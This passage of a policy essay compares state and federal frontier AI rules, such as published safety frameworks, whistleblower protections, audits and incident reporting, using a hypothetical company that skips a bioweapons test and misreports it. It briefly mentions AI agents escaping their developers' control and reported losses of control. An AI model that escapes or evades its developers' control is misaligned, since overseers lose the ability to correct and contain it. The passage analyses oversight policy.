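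Researchers could learn sooner by counting smaller failures. If ten developers each lost control of an AI agent 20 times a year, a law that halved these failures would cut the total from 200 to 100, and the drop would be obvious within a year or two. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which suggests that such events are common enough to count. But every company would have to use the same definition, and someone outside the companies would have to check the counts, because otherwise the company that looked hardest for failures would appear to be the most dangerous.

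## Does each approach need the other, and what do federal proposals choose?

The main argument for combining publication with whistleblower protection is that someone other than a company's managers has to check its account of its own failures, and employees can often do this most easily. A published framework gives them specific promises to compare with what the company does, and they can tell officials when a published claim is false.

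### A skipped test in three states

Suppose in mid-2027 a large frontier developer has promised in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. The test takes two weeks. A rival announces a launch date, so the company releases its own model early without running the test. It writes in its transparency report that it assessed the biological risk as planned, but one of its safety testers knows this is false.

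Outsiders would probably not notice the broken promise. The Midas Project was able to question the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's public documents seemed to conflict, but in this case the framework and the report agree. The tester can't easily report a danger, because nobody knows whether the model can help with a weapon. She knows only that the company broke its promise, and how much that helps her depends on where she works.

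In California, the company has broken the law twice, by not following its framework and by making a false statement about it. The tester can take the framework, the transparency report and the empty test schedule to the attorney general without having to show that the model is dangerous. An engineer outside the safety team could make the same report under the state's general whistleblower law.

In New York, the company has broken the RAISE Act in the same two ways, and the general whistleblower law should protect the tester if she reports it. If her supervisor ordered the shortcut, she can probably skip the usual step of telling him first. New York officials could learn of the skipped test from her, but she would take a somewhat greater risk than in California, which has extra protections.

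In Connecticut, the company has broken no frontier AI rule, and no state agency can enforce the promise it posted for California. The tester might argue that the false report deceived customers, which could break the state's general law against deceptive business practices and so give her a suspected violation to report. If the company had published nothing, she would have no false claim to cite, and her warning might go no further than the company's internal channel.

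### Do the routes add up or multiply?

Published frameworks and whistleblower protections can be useful together without depending on each other. If outsiders comparing documents caught 10% of broken promises and employees independently reported 20%, together they would expose 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If a definite, enforceable promise also made employees twice as likely to report, raising their share to 40%, the total would be 46% (1 − 0.9 × 0.6).

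The percentages are invented, but they illustrate two separate claims. The rise to 28% depends only on outsiders and employees noticing different things, which seems almost certain. The rise to 46% also depends on the framework changing what employees do. It might, because the tester in the skipped-test example has a much clearer legal position in California than in Connecticut, but nobody has measured whether employees respond to that difference.

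### The case for one route alone

The tester doesn't strictly need a public promise. She can read her employer's internal policies, so she would have the same thing to report if the company had filed a binding promise only with a regulator. A law requiring the test would also give her something to report. She benefits from the state's power to enforce the promise, while publication mainly helps outsiders.

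Whistleblower protection also costs companies less, and lawmakers can pass it without agreeing on what a framework should contain. A law that protects reports of any serious danger can cover problems that nobody thought to list. For example, if a model encouraged many teenagers to harm themselves, a framework about weapons and cyberattacks would be of little use, but an employee could still report the danger to an official.

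A framework could even make a whistleblower's position worse. A company that has promised only to weigh the evidence can answer her complaint by showing that it held a meeting and weighed it. An official might find that answer more convincing than one from a company with no framework.

Publication can also work without whistleblowers, so it doesn't depend on anyone risking a career. Zhu found hundreds of changed commitments by reading public documents. A company that knows outsiders will compare its documents has some reason to be careful even if no employee speaks up.

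These are good reasons to think that either route is better than nothing, but each has a serious weakness by itself. Outsiders can't catch a false claim that fits the company's other claims. An official who hears about a danger that breaks no law may have no power to do more than warn people. Whistleblower protection can stand alone most easily where the law protects reports of such dangers and gives somebody the power to stop them, and Connecticut's act does neither very well.

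### What would an audit add?

An auditor would ask for the results of the biological-weapons test and would probably discover that there weren't any, even if no employee was brave enough to report it. From 2028, Illinois's annual audits should catch failures of this kind, though perhaps many months after the company released the model.

Auditors may still need help from employees. A company willing to lie in its transparency report might also give the auditor false records, and an employee could tell the auditor which ones to distrust. But the law may not protect an employee who does this, because California's list of who may receive a report doesn't clearly include outside auditors, and Illinois's wording is very similar. OpenAI's dispute with the researcher who dealt with METR shows that this problem can arise in practice.

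Lawmakers could fix this by adding auditors to the list of people who may receive a protected report. An auditor could then check the report against the company's files, and the employee wouldn't have to decide whether the problem was serious enough to take to the government.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, a federal bill that relies entirely on insiders. It would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", but it wouldn't require companies to publish or file anything.

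A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who found a new model's weights on a poorly protected server could report the lapse, even if nobody had stolen the weights and the company had broken no law.

An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger needn't be illegal or threaten 50 lives. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. They consider it better suited to AI than California's much higher threshold.

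The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still make it harder for an employee to claim protection. If she discovers a danger on Monday and calls a senator on Tuesday, her employer could argue that it hadn't yet failed to respond. She would have to show that she reasonably believed it had, which would be easier if she had already warned a manager who ignored her.

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, with no minimum for revenue or computing power. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate. An auditor the company had hired might count, but a journalist wouldn't.

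A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), she wouldn't get a reward for reporting.

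The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts. Workers usually know when their employer has fired them, so the limit in practice may often be three years, although Legal 500 describes it as six.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. A company also couldn't make a worker go through private arbitration before using them. Under such a law, OpenAI couldn't have relied on its old exit agreements to defeat a retaliation claim by a former employee who had warned Congress. Canceling that person's vested equity would probably have counted as retaliation too, because the bill covers the terms of "post-employment".

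But the bill doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements or protect public criticism, so Daniel Kokotajlo would still have had to risk his equity to speak freely to the press. It also protects only "lawful" acts, so a company might argue that an employee lost her protection by copying confidential files.

### The skipped test under Grassley's bill

The bill would give the tester limited help. The company broke a promise that California enforces, but that isn't a violation of federal law. She also can't point to a specific danger, because the company never ran the test that might have revealed one.

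She could plausibly argue that the false transparency report broke federal consumer-protection law, or that releasing the model without the test was itself a failure to respond to a danger. A court could accept either argument, but she couldn't be sure of that before she spoke. If Congress also required companies to follow their published frameworks, skipping the test would clearly violate federal law, and her report to an official would clearly be protected. So even a broad whistleblower law works better in this case when another law makes the framework binding.

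### Grassley's attempts to pass the bill

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote. Grassley's original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

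In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on November 5. Other AI legislation also stalled. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection stopped a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) found it unclear in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

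Unless Congress passes Grassley's bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists transparency requirements, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections among his proposals. The firm cautions that divided government makes it uncertain which laws can pass.

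### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that combines both approaches. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and release public reports on new models. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.

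Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This legal duty is a stronger safeguard than permitting employees to speak, because an employee may stay silent.

The government could block a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of harm that met California's threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. An untested model would probably not meet this standard, because the department would have no test result to show the judge. The department would first need to learn that the test was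 missing and then get the company to run it.

In return, the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts doesn't list whistleblower laws among those at risk. California and New York would gain outside evaluators, but New York might lose its power to add new reporting requirements, and Illinois might lose its audits.

State lawmakers had already objected to a House proposal to stop states from regulating AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter in June warning that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own state bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. That bill died after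 the White House opposed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Similar worries apply to Anthropic's draft, although neither the letter nor Fiefia's complaint was about it. If Congress wrote a weak definition of a safety incident, states might be unable to correct it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a single set of rules that it helped to write. But the draft would bind the company to tests and outside reviews that California doesn't require. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that it is time to "go beyond transparency" to binding rules.

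### The House's FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a broader draft in June 2026. The contents list of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) puts transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections under one heading. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes audits twice a year by specialized organizations, which would get some protection from lawsuits. The draft also included the three-year limit on state laws, which LawAI describes as Trahan's main concession.

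In July, the two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower protections. Obernolte co-sponsors the separate whistleblower bill and may have expected it to supply them, though this is a guess. New York made a similar choice, but it has a broad general whistleblower law to fall back on. Sayidali and colleagues note that there is no single federal equivalent, and that existing protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

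The FRONTIER Act would otherwise require more disclosure than SB 53 does. A new federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop a company from promising only to weigh the evidence. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the public would get a redacted version of the audit report. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a framework missing for a year could cost it up to $365 million. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

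The definition of a large developer also differs. In the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company qualifies if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would cover a start-up that spends heavily but sells little, which California mostly exempts.

Developers would report critical safety incidents to the federal official, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. These incidents include any loss of control over a model and any theft of its weights, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" precisely.

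The largest companies would also need a licensed outside verifier with access at any time to unredacted material. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. In the skipped-test case, the verifier could ask for the missing results before the yearly audit.

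### Pre-release access and the White House Accord

Under some proposals, developers would tell the government a great deal and the public almost nothing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would normally have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. It might notice a skipped test before the model is released. The bill would go beyond President Trump's June 2026 order, under which developers can choose to give the government early access.

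Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a framework that focuses on incidents. Crowell & Moring reports that developers would have to promptly disclose losses of control, failures of critical safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities. The required disclosures include some dangers that a company has discovered but that haven't yet caused harm. California's incident rules mostly don't cover such dangers.

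The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies instead on voluntary promises that nobody can enforce in court. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might tell the board about a skipped test, but the Accord gives the public and regulators no enforceable right to be told. Breaking an Accord promise is not in itself illegal, so an employee who reported it would not necessarily be reporting a breach of the law.

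The table compares what the main federal proposals and the Accord would reveal.

| Proposal | What the public would see | What the government would see | New protection for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nothing new | Whatever insiders choose to report | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans and reports on new models | Incident reports and evaluators' warnings | Yes |
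| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frameworks, reports on new models and redacted audits | Incident reports, risks from internal use and verifiers' warnings | None in its sponsor's summary |
| House bill on NSA reviews | No publication duty reported | Models, test information and release plans before release | None reported |
| White House Accord | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed | None reported |

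### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause may also reach existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of laws it targets. The office doesn't name Connecticut's law, presumably because it has no requirements in these areas.

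Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas either, so California's employee rules would probably survive. Covered employees could still report a catastrophic danger, but if the state could no longer enforce its publication rules, there would be no breach of those rules to report. An employee who learned of a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of federal law. Employees in Connecticut would have less protection if the company's framework became a purely federal promise and no federal whistleblower law passed, although the state's older law would at least let them report the federal violation to a public body.

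Industry groups want one national standard because different state rules are expensive to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports one group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about frontier laws that three states wrote in nearly the same words. The argument for a single standard would be stronger if many more states passed frontier laws with different definitions.

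On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would replace the ban with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. She hasn't yet published the full text, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem that it may be hard to decide which law is more protective. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, but in most cases only after someone has been harmed. A federal law might cover losses of control that harm no one, but give companies longer to report them. A court that compared the laws as a whole might discard New York's deadline, while one that compared them duty by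 duty might require companies to follow both the federal definition of an incident and New York's deadline.
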